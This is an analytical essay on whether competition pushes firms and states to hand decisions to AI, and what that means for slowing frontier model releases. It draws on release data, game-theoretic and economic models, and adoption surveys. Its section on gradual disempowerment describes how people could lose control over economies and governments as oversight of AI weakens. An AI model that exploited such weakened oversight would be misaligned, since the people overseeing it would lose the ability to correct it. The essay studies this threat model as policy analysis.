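# Whether competition forces firms and states to rely on AI decisions, and what that implies for limiting how fast new models arrive

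## The argument and the terms it uses

Firms and governments use AI systems to help make decisions and, increasingly, to make them outright. Much of the debate over how to govern AI is about whether they have a choice. One common view is that they do not, because an organisation that leaves its decisions to people will lose customers, money or wars to one that relies on AI. Each new model renews this pressure, and developers now release a stronger one every month or two. Some people who hold this view want a common rule that slows the arrival of new models, while others conclude that no company or country can safely accept such a rule.

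The premise appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect that "those who refuse to rely on AI to guide decisions" will fall behind competitors who do. Replacing human managers with AI will then seem inevitable, they argue, because any other course "courts immediate economic disadvantage". They argue that armed forces without AI would also be outmatched.

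### Assisted and delegated decisions

Relying on AI can mean either AI-assisted decisions or delegation. In an AI-assisted decision, a person decides using an AI system's analysis or recommendation. Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision without a person judging each case.

When a supermarket chain orders milk, the decision is AI-assisted if a buyer reads an AI system's sales forecast and then sets the order. The chain has delegated the decision if the system sends orders to the dairy every night and the buyer sees a monthly summary. Similarly, a tax authority can have its inspectors use an AI system's risk scores to choose which returns to audit, or it can let the system choose the returns and send out the demands for payment. The distinction is less clear in practice. An inspector who approves four hundred recommendations a day can hardly have judged each one,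 so the authority has in effect delegated those decisions.

The premise depends on whether AI guides decisions or makes them. Hendrycks and colleagues begin with the first and end with the second, and they connect the two through speed. In their account, once AI-managed operations set the pace, people need still more AI just to keep up, and attempts at oversight only confirm that commerce has become too fast for people to understand. That may be right, but it is a separate claim from saying that firms need AI guidance, because a firm might need AI analysis to stay in business and still lose little by leaving the final choice to a person.

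How much an organisation can delegate also depends on what models can do unattended. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model for technical work, describes engineering jobs that run for days while the model coordinates hundreds of subordinate AI agents. Outside testing has shown more modest results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models complained of unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon. For some kinds of work, then, the choice between assistance and delegation is still partly hypothetical.

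### Releases and development

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Models quickly drop out of this category as more capable ones appear, so a rule written for "frontier models" applies to different products within months.

The public often gets access to a frontier model only after others have used it. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public can use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before the release, the company's engineers used the new model to complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. A developer may also give a model to selected users before releasing it publicly. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a strictly limited set of users in early April 2026, as *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude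 Fable 5* recounts. It released an updated version to the general public on 9 June as Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes that version's main safeguard, which passes risky questions on biology or hacking to a weaker model.

Release cadence means how often developers release stronger models and how large each step is. Development speed is how fast the best existing models improve, including those that only their developers can use. One can change without the other. A company can split a single advance into several small releases. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, noted a faster release cadence and a small gain in intelligence. Public access can also stop while development continues. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 worldwide in June after a US government order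 and restored it on 1 July, as the technology site tbreak reported, and by 1 September it had a successor on sale. Anyone who wants to slow AI therefore has to say which one they mean. A rule that only delays public releases leaves a developer free to use its newest model to build the next one.

### The pace in 2026

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the data site Globaia, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The scale is arbitrary, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. The table lists the scores of leading 2026 releases.

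| Public release | Model | Developer | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | almost certainly below GPT-6 Astra |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 |
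| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | among the top two |

The scores up to June come from Epoch AI's trend data. The autumn scores come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, except for the ranking of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is Hong's. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered the release of Fable 5.1. The date of OpenAI's November launch comes from Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

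How quickly new models seem to arrive depends on which releases one counts. Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 are 153 days apart, but Fable 5.1 came between them, so Anthropic's customers saw gaps of 84 and 69 days. Across the industry, the gaps between the four record-setting models from February to June were 28, 49 and 47 days. The size of the improvements also varied. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point, well within the margin of error, while GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 each raised the record by about five points or more.

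The index gives a steadier measure of capability. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The earlier kind of model had improved by 6 points a year. Fable 5 was almost exactly on the newer trend line. The trend implied a gain of about 6 points over the next 153 days, but the actual gain was between 11 and 12, which put Fable 5.2 at the upper edge of the range where Epoch AI expected nine in ten new record-setters to fall. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point, and Epoch AI had just changed its scoring method, which moved scores by about one point on average. Fourteen points a year is therefore the better-supported figure, though the autumn results suggest that it may already be too low.

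### The argument in four steps

Different authors stress different parts of the case for competitive pressure. Laid out in order, it runs as follows.

1. Organisations that delegate decisions to AI gain something that their rivals want, such as speed or lower costs.
2. Refusing to delegate is therefore costly, and it costs more as more rivals delegate.
3. Each stronger model renews the pressure, because it can handle decisions that were not worth delegating before.
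4. Legislatures, regulators, courts and workforces need time to adapt, and more of it than the gap between models allows.

If all four hold, competition will carry delegation beyond what anyone is able to supervise, even though nobody set out to give up control.

One organisation's gain from using AI puts another at a disadvantage only if the two compete, as supermarkets and armies do. A tax authority that keeps its human inspectors may collect less money, but no rival authority will take its taxpayers away. The pressure to rely on AI should therefore be weaker in much of government than in retail or defence. Where competition is strong, organisations that refuse to rely on AI may also shrink or disappear, so reliance could spread even if nobody changes their mind.

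The claim about renewal rests on the release dates. A firm whose board chose in January 2026 to keep some decision in human hands would have seen at least six new record-setting models by mid-November, each giving the firm's rivals a new reason to try delegation. Releases should not all count equally, because a one-point gain on the index is unlikely to change which decisions a supermarket can hand over.

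Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for the claim about slow institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in the several years the US Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. At the trend rate, the index rises 28 points in two years, well over the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But the order that took Fable 5 off the market came within weeks of its launch, so the executive branch can evidently act at the pace of model releases when it sees an emergency. Lawmaking takes longer, as does learning which decisions an AI system gets wrong.

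### Two opposite conclusions

Those who refuse to delegate decisions to AI are harmed mainly by falling behind rivals that do delegate. A supermarket that delegates nothing loses little if its competitors delegate nothing either. Some people infer that the solution is a limit that applies to everyone at once. This could be a pause, which means halting the training or improvement of frontier models for a fixed time or until some condition is met. It could also be pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, without stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours pacing. He regards commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom as "very real" and proposes legislation, including speed limits, that would bind both his own company and its competitors.

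Others argue that obeying a limit puts a firm or state at the same disadvantage as refusing to rely on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this thinking to advocates of a hands-off policy, who fear that any requirement on American companies would let China win. They reject that policy but use similar reasoning against a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the same hazardous capabilities that would trigger a halt, and that without a means of verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. They still want some form of restraint and propose deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous projects.

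The disagreement is therefore largely about whom a limit would cover. The premise that competition forces reliance on AI decisions supports a limit if it binds every serious rival and each can check that the others comply, but counts against a limit that leaves out important rivals. Amodei's position reflects both points, since he wants a common rule for companies but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

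Both camps also tend to overlook a gap in the argument. The original premise concerns organisations that cannot refuse to use AI, but the limits under discussion apply to developers. Releasing new models more slowly would ease the pressure that each release brings, but it would not stop supermarkets or ministries from delegating decisions to the models they already have. Supporters of pacing can reply that this is acceptable, because they want to give institutions time to catch up with those models.

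### Three strengths of necessity

"Firms have to use AI" can mean that delegating decisions to AI is useful, that refusing to do so is costly, or that an organisation cannot survive without it. Suppose the supermarket chain earns three cents of profit on each dollar of sales, and its rivals save money by letting AI decide what stock to order.

- If the rivals keep the saving as extra profit, delegation is useful to them and the refusing chain is, for the moment, no worse off than before.
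- If they save one cent per dollar and cut their prices to match, the chain can follow them down and live on two cents. Refusing is costly.
- If they save four cents and pass it all on, the chain loses money on every sale at the new price. It must then delegate, find some other advantage or close.

Different policies follow from each case. If delegation is merely useful, an organisation can hold back alone, and competition is a weak argument both for a common limit and for warnings against limits. If refusing to delegate causes a loss, people can estimate that loss, share it or decide to accept it, and a limit with some gaps may still do good. If survival depends on delegating, so that one rival outside the limit can destroy those who follow it, only a limit that covers almost everyone is safe to accept.

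Competitive pressure to rely on AI can vary in strength within a single organisation. An army might need AI-assisted intelligence analysis to survive but find delegating targeting decisions to AI only useful. The pressure can also change over time, because rivals who reinvest a small saving from AI each year may build a lead that an organisation refusing to use it cannot survive.

Hendrycks and colleagues move along this scale without saying so. They describe those who refuse AI first as "outpaced", then as economically disadvantaged, and in the military case as outmatched, with the nation's security in danger. Each stronger claim needs stronger evidence. Figures on how many firms have adopted AI suggest that managers find it useful. Showing that refusal is costly requires comparing adopters with similar firms that held back, and showing that it is fatal requires finding refusers that failed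 because they refused.

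## How competition could force delegation

The case that refusing to delegate decisions to AI could become fatal rests mainly on reasoning about how competitors respond to one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* outlines it briefly, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop it at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. In their view, economies and states have mostly served people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI systems can fill those roles better, organisations no longer need people, and those that keep people in charge anyway lose out to those that do not.

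### From cheap decisions to dependence

The argument starts with cost and speed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, run it day and night and retrain it quickly. A human supermarket buyer takes years to train and can work only part of the day. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow workplace rules for their staff, and few similar obligations apply to software. Most of this is already true, but the claim that AI systems will eventually make better as well as faster decisions about investment and supply chains is a forecast.

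Cheaper decisions then put pressure on rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control, perhaps far enough to become uncompetitive. They argue for this but do not compare firms that kept oversight with firms that dropped it. Two critics of such arguments, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describe an observed case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). TikTok put pressure on other social media companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms in their feeds. Nobody at those companies judges each choice of what a user sees next, so competition did spread delegation there, though a single bad choice does the company almost no harm.

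A firm or state that refuses to delegate decisions to AI may first face competitors that don't delegate them either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. A supermarket could match such a team by giving its buyers an AI system and letting them make the final choice.

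Hendrycks and colleagues expect companies to grow gradually more dependent on AI because they will need more of it to keep up. In their account, AI systems start with emails and paperwork, then run complex projects, then supervise departments, and finally manage supply chains too complex for anyone to follow. The early stages are familiar, but the last is still hypothetical. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a theoretical paper on markets run by AI systems, reports no known case of an AI system setting a company's strategy from start to finish. Companies use AI for parts of the work, such as drafting options or forecasting demand.

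Supervision may also weaken as AI systems grow more reliable. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon that motivating people to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as its reliability improves. A plausible explanation is that an inspector who finds one mistake in ten thousand cases has little reason to check the next case carefully.

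Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to then lose the skills they would need to take charge again. Kulveit and colleagues add that this loss can begin before AI can do the job, because firms stop training people, and people stop training themselves, for work they expect AI to take over. That expectation then helps to make them dependent on AI. Neither paper measures the effect.

By this point, going back to human decisions is hard. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption. A supermarket chain that has used automatic ordering for ten years would have to hire buyers and train them in a job that none of its staff remember how to do, while keeping its shelves stocked.

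Firms could also keep delegating to AI even if stopping would not ruin them. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* presents a mathematical model of a market in which every firm lets an AI system choose its business model. Each system learns only from the strategies it has tried, so it learns to forecast their results almost perfectly but may keep misjudging better ones it has never tried. The market settles down, and profits can remain high. A manager could restart the learning by giving the system a new business model to consider, but has little reason to do so while profits are good. The result is about idealised agents, but it shows that delegation can persist because firms are comfortable with it.

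Governments might not step in, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on shaping law and public opinion, as tobacco companies did. If a government does rescue displaced workers by sharing out AI profits, Kulveit and colleagues argue, its citizens will then depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The extension to AI is an inference from these historical cases.

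### A game between two firms

A small game shows why firms might delegate even if they can see all this coming. Two firms each decide whether to delegate some class of decisions, and the table gives their yearly profits, with firm A's first.

| | B keeps decisions with people | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps decisions with people** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **A delegates** | 12, 5 | 8, 8 |

If B holds back, A earns 12 by delegating and 10 by holding back. If B delegates, A earns 8 by delegating and 5 by holding back. Delegating is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both delegate and earn 8, although each would have earned 10 if neither had delegated.

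We have assumed so far that delegated decisions never go wrong. If each delegating firm expects to lose L per year from errors, its expected yearly profit falls by L.

- When L is below 2, nothing changes. Delegating is still the better reply to anything the rival does.
- When L is between 2 and 3, each firm does best by copying the other. If both hold back, neither wants to move first, and if both delegate, neither wants to stop alone.
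- When L is above 3, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

In the middle range, A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If A puts that probability at p, holding back earns A an average of 5 + 5p and delegating earns 8 + 4p − L, so A should hold back if p is greater than 3 − L. A has to be more than 80 percent sure of B's restraint if the error loss is 2.2, but only more than 20 percent sure if it is 2.8. A public promise or an industry standard could change the outcome in this range, whereas at a loss of 1 neither firm would have any reason to keep its word.

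The same range makes delegation hard to undo. Suppose better models bring the error loss down from 4 to 1. Two firms that began without delegating can continue that way until the loss drops below 2, and then both delegate. If a run of expensive mistakes later raises the loss to 2.5, neither stops, because it would be stopping alone. The loss has to pass 3 before they stop, even though nobody has lost any skills.

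L includes only the losses that the firm itself bears. If a firm's errors cost 4 in total but its customers bear 3 of that, L is 1 and the firm delegates. A liability rule that made the firm pay the full 4 would reverse its decision without banning delegation.

These numbers are all invented, and the conclusion depends on how much a firm earns when only its rival delegates. If that firm earned 9 instead of 5, it would do better to keep holding back, and the market would settle with only one of the two firms delegating.

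Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have published a fuller model with the same logic. In their model, firms decide how many tasks to move from workers to AI, and the harm comes from laid-off workers spending less. Each automated task saves the firm s, but the industry loses ℓ in spending. If there are N firms, the firm that automates keeps the whole saving but bears only ℓ/N of the loss, and its competitors bear the rest. It therefore starts to automate once s exceeds ℓ/N, while the firms as a group gain only if s exceeds ℓ.

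Suppose a task pays a wage of 1, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and laid-off workers recover 30 percent of their lost income. Automating the task then costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35 in sales, spread evenly across its firms. If AI does the task for 0.9, the firm that automates it saves 0.1. With three firms, each bears about 0.12 of the lost sales, which is more than the saving, so none automates. With four, each bears just under 0.09, so they begin to automate, even though each would earn more if none did. In the paper's example, AI does the task for 0.3, and firms in a market with very many competitors automate twice as many tasks as would maximise their joint profit. More productive AI makes the excess larger, because each firm automates more to gain market share, but its rivals do the same and the gains cancel out.

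Foreseeing the problem does not help these firms avoid it, and a voluntary agreement would not hold because each firm gains by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on automation equal to the lost sales each firm ignores would fix the problem.

The model is about jobs, however, and a firm can replace many workers while people still make its decisions. The size of the effect also depends on the assumption that workers spend half their pay on their own industry's products, which is far too much for an industry such as groceries or banking. If they spend one-twentieth instead, firms in the crowded market automate only about 5 percent too much, so the mechanism is more convincing for a whole economy than for a single industry.

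### How fast selection works

Both models assume that managers choose the more profitable option. Delegation could also spread without any such choice, if firms that delegate outgrow the rest. Suppose the two groups start with equal sales in a market, and the ratio of the delegating firms' sales to the other firms' sales grows by a factor of 1 + g each year. The delegating firms' sales are then ten times as large after ln 10 / ln(1 + g) years.

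| Adopters' growth advantage per year | Years from equal shares to ten to one |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | 116 |
| 5 percent | 47 |
| 10 percent | 24 |
| 20 percent | 13 |
| 2 percent at first, rising by 2 points each year | 16 |

Even the large advantage shifts shares slowly compared with how often new models are released. In the 153 days between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, a 20 percent advantage would have moved equal shares to about 52 against 48. In the last row, a small lead that widens with each new generation of models has nearly as much effect in 16 years as a large constant lead has in 13. The argument therefore depends more on the claim that stronger models renew the pressure than on the size of today's gains.

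Economists have older reasons to doubt that selection is severe. Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950 that a firm needs only some profit to survive, not the largest profit possible. He still thought selection shaped markets, but on his account a supermarket chain can survive on a thinner margin than its rivals. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey of productivity research documents large, lasting productivity differences between producers in the same industry. Those differences would be much smaller if competition quickly removed less efficient producers.

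Supporters of the argument can reply that competition could force delegation in other ways than through the faster growth of firms that delegate. A firm that loses money on every sale closes long before faster-growing rivals would have taken its market share. Investors may also act sooner, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to favour companies that can expand without hiring. These points are reasonable, but they require a large cost advantage, or at least investors who believe in one. Ordinary, gradual selection would give most firms that refuse to delegate decades to change their minds.

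### Slow adoption and costly errors

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that adoption will be fast enough to create such pressure. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow process of changing how organisations work. Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely raised measured productivity, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers around electric power.

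Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that unreliable systems hurt companies. A widely sold tool from the software company Epic, meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That input made the tool look accurate in testing but left it useless when a warning was needed. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo overtook Cruise, which had expanded more aggressively, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. Uber, which had the laxest safety culture of the three, had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that safety caused much of this difference in success. In terms of the two-firm game, they are claiming that L is high and that the firm usually bears it.

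That holds only where people can trace the harm. People can link a car crash to the carmaker within hours, whereas researchers still dispute how recommendation feeds affect users. Narayanan and Kapoor draw this contrast and conclude that market forces were probably not enough in social media. They note that American meatpacking, mining and steamboats all had races to the bottom on safety, and that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the costs of their carelessness.

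Narayanan and Kapoor write that if a company requires human approval of every AI action, the human usually becomes a rubber stamp or the company "is outcompeted by a less safe solution". They expect companies to stay in control through audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. But an AI system that acts on its own while people watch for trouble is still making delegated decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept that competition favours delegation, though they deny that it must lead to a loss of control. Their analysis excludes military AI.

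The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. By its own account, its strongest support is the group's whole body of forecasts, so readers who doubt that progress will be so fast will not find it decisive. *AI is not normal technology*, a forum post, also disputes the normal-technology view overall, but grants that the view's proponents make good points about slow adoption. That view has barely changed in its newest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

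The evidence in the 2025 essay comes from weaker models than today's, so it is less persuasive where the obstacle to adoption was reliability. The lesson from electricity is less affected, because factories still had to be rebuilt however good the motors became. Slow adoption can also hurt those who refuse to delegate. They face few delegating rivals for now, but a rival that finishes reorganising first may keep its lead for years because others cannot copy the change quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan observe in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that attackers can cause harm without any slow organisational change. A bank might therefore need automated defences against hackers long before it needs to automate its lending.

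### Resistance and expectation

Another criticism is that the story leaves out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He finds that every feedback loop in them makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Past changes met plenty of opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds under different institutions, with the European Union and China each restraining it in ways that the United States does not.

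Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, predicting that governments with AI-run police and surveillance could stop unrest before it had any effect, and that companies would use their wealth to win the public over. Jedlička thinks they treat resistance too briefly, and he is right that the outcome is far from settled. His machine-breakers show that people resist, but he acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived, so we can learn little from them about whether resistance succeeds. The screenwriters support his case better, because a union can bargain for rules that apply to many competing employers at once, so no studio loses to another by following them.

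Jedlička's complaint that the mechanisms are vague is now less true of the economic ones. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas specify one mechanism exactly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how firms combine people and AI, and finds that steadily improving AI can displace workers gradually or all at once. In some cases, unemployment rises slowly and then jumps as AI systems get better at coordinating. This makes it harder to be confident that institutions will see the change coming and adjust in time. However, both models describe who does the work, and there is still no comparable account of how a change in who does the work becomes a change in who holds authority.

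Jedlička also stresses that people act on what they believe about a technology. If depositors think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Firms that believe they must rely on AI to compete could likewise create that pressure by acting on the belief. When the payments company Block cut nearly half its 10,000 staff in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that rivalry between states adds to the pressure, because it lets people portray a slowdown as weakness even when its purpose is to protect an organisation's skills.

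In the two-firm game with an error loss of 2.5, a firm should delegate if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. Confident announcements that everyone will soon delegate could then lead both firms to delegate, even though holding back would have been quite stable and better for both. With a loss of 1, the announcements would change nothing because the firms would delegate anyway.

### When delegation would be necessary

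Delegating a decision is necessary for an organisation's survival only if all of the following are true of that decision in that organisation.

1. Rivals delegate that decision and can take away something the organisation cannot live without, such as its customers or its territory.
2. Delegating beats an AI-assisted decision by a person. Beating a person who has no AI is not enough.
3. The advantage is larger than the refuser can absorb, or it grows with each generation of models until it is.
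4. Errors cost the delegating rivals less than they gain, either because errors are rare or because somebody else pays for them.
5. The refuser has no shelter, such as a rule that binds its rivals too, or customers who will pay more for human judgement.
6. An organisation that starts late cannot catch up. If it can, it may safely wait and let others make the first mistakes.

If only some of these conditions hold, refusing may still be expensive, but an organisation can survive it. The tax authority fails the first condition because it has no rivals. The supermarket has many rivals, and a wrong milk order costs little, so competition there is likely to favour using AI in some form. It is much less clear that competition favours delegation over assistance. Milk orders go out once a day, so a buyer with a good forecast has time to check each one before sending it, which would be impossible if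 decisions had to be made within milliseconds.

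## What firms gain by adopting AI, and what refusers lose

Researchers have begun to measure some of the conditions that would make delegating decisions to AI necessary, mainly how many firms delegate and how much they gain. Most large firms now use AI in some way, but few let it act alone on important decisions, and the average gain is still small. Software development is the main exception.

### How widely and deeply firms use AI

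For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69 percent of firms use AI, most often to generate text. More than two thirds of the executives use it themselves, for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

Over almost the same months, the US Census Bureau put the share of American firms using AI at 18 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that these firms employ 32 percent of workers, so larger firms are more likely to use it. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the American surveys in April. TechInformed reports that it attributed their different results to who responds, whether minor uses count and how the question is worded. The Census Bureau's figure had been about 10 percent until November 2025,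 when the bureau broadened its question from producing goods or services to any business function. With the new wording, the share had passed 21 percent by the second quarter of 2026, TechInformed reports.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 finance executives. The median company with at least 500 workers planned to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median smaller company planned to spend $12,500. These figures don't measure how much a firm depends on AI. Most of the money goes on subscriptions, services and training, which a firm can cancel far more easily than its power supply.

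However, use is growing quickly inside firms that already have AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) draws on records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organisations. The amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced for customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and almost fourfold among organisations that had adopted it by the start of that period. OpenAI employs or pays all of the researchers. The records also show that staff mainly use the product for writing, communication and pulling information together, and that early-career workers send many more messages than senior colleagues. The growth in text is therefore weak evidence about who makes a firm's decisions.

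In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) tried to measure dependence on AI directly. They took every passage about AI from the annual reports of America's largest listed companies and had a language model score each company from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business). US law forbids materially false statements in these reports, which should limit boasting. In 2025, 11 percent of the companies scored 5 and another 10 percent scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected financial results from it. The table gives the shares for some industries.

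| Industry | Deeply integrated | In production | Pilot | Exploring or no mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 70% | 7% | 23% | 0% |
| Retailing | 6% | 6% | 53% | 35% |
| Energy | 5% | 5% | 23% | 68% |
| Banks | 0% | 8% | 85% | 8% |
| Food and other staples retail | 0% | 0% | 29% | 71% |

The last row covers only a handful of companies, but a large supermarket chain would belong in it. Unlike a software company, such a chain faces few listed rivals that describe AI as central to their business.

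### Profits and productivity

Most executives have not yet seen a benefit from AI. When Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about the previous three years, 89 percent reported that AI had no effect on sales per employee, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment. Executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, while those in the United States expect 2.25 percent.

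Baslandze and colleagues found somewhat faster gains. They calculate that AI raised productivity by about 0.6 percent in 2025, based on the changes in revenue and staffing that finance executives attributed to it. The executives' forecasts imply a further 1.6 percent at smaller companies and 2.4 percent at large ones in 2026. Of the outcomes surveyed, the executives expected the speed and accuracy of decisions to improve most, by about 3 percent. When asked directly about productivity, they gave higher figures than their revenue and staffing answers implied. Baslandze and colleagues think the missing revenue will arrive later, or that quality has improved in ways that sales do not yet capture, but the gap could also come from executives being too optimistic.

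Gains of this size among rivals would not ruin a supermarket chain that refuses AI and earns three cents on each dollar of sales. If wages take ten cents of each dollar and rivals raise their productivity by 1.4 percent, they save about 0.14 cents per dollar. A refusing chain that matched their price cuts would still earn 2.86 cents. Saving four cents on wages alone would let rivals push the refuser into a loss, but they would have to cut their wage bills by 40 percent. Rivals might also waste less stock or attract more customers, and the best of them will beat the average. The executives made their forecasts before the stronger models of 2026 came out, so 1.4 percent may prove too low, but the true figure would have to be many times higher to ruin a chain that refused.

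Yu and colleagues report a much larger difference in profits. They compared each company with itself over time, adjusting for changes that affected all companies in a given year. Outside the technology sector, companies' profit margins were two to three percentage points lower when they were exploring or piloting AI than when they reported no use, and 12.6 points higher when they had integrated it deeply. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. A firm pays for data systems and reorganisation first and benefits later.

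If the J-curve is real, a company that refuses AI would seem to lose little for several years, and for a while would even do slightly better than one halfway through adopting it, but it would lose much more later. The evidence for the upper end of the curve is thin, because only 19 companies outside technology had reached deep integration. The evidence for the dip is also weak, because the dip loses statistical significance when Yu and colleagues compare companies only with others in the same sector and year. The gain from deep integration remains in that comparison.

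Yu and colleagues found no link between AI adoption and revenue per employee, and they do not claim that AI caused the higher profits. Profitable companies can more easily afford to adopt it. Chatterji and colleagues found that listed companies with ChatGPT Enterprise were larger, were more valuable and spent more on research than those without it. These advantages may have existed before the companies adopted AI, so simply comparing adopters with refusers could overstate its benefits.

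### Experiments with small firms

Random assignment avoids this problem. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. All of them received access to frontier models, credits for using them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

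The startups that studied the cases found 44 percent more uses for AI than the others, were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment, and their demand for staff was no higher. One startup with no technical employees built an AI system that checked compliance and priced bids, and went from no revenue to $40,000 within the ten-week programme.

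This experiment is the best evidence so far that AI can change a firm's fortunes, and it suggests that buying AI tools does little to protect a firm from a rival that knows where to use them. But every startup in the experiment had AI, so the result does not show what a firm would lose by refusing it. The revenue gains were also largest among the top tenth of startups. A few new customers can double the revenue of such young companies, whereas an established supermarket chain could not double its revenue by changing how it orders milk.

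AI advice harmed some businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs with businesses such as poultry farms and fast-food stalls. They gave a random group a WhatsApp assistant that used GPT-4, a 2023 model, and gave the others a written business guide. They detected no average effect on revenue and profits. In the published version, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15 percent.

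Stronger and weaker business owners asked similar questions and received similar suggestions, but acted on different ones. Weaker owners tended to follow generic advice to cut prices and advertise, which can lower revenue and raise costs. Stronger owners picked out changes that suited their business, such as using another source of power during blackouts.

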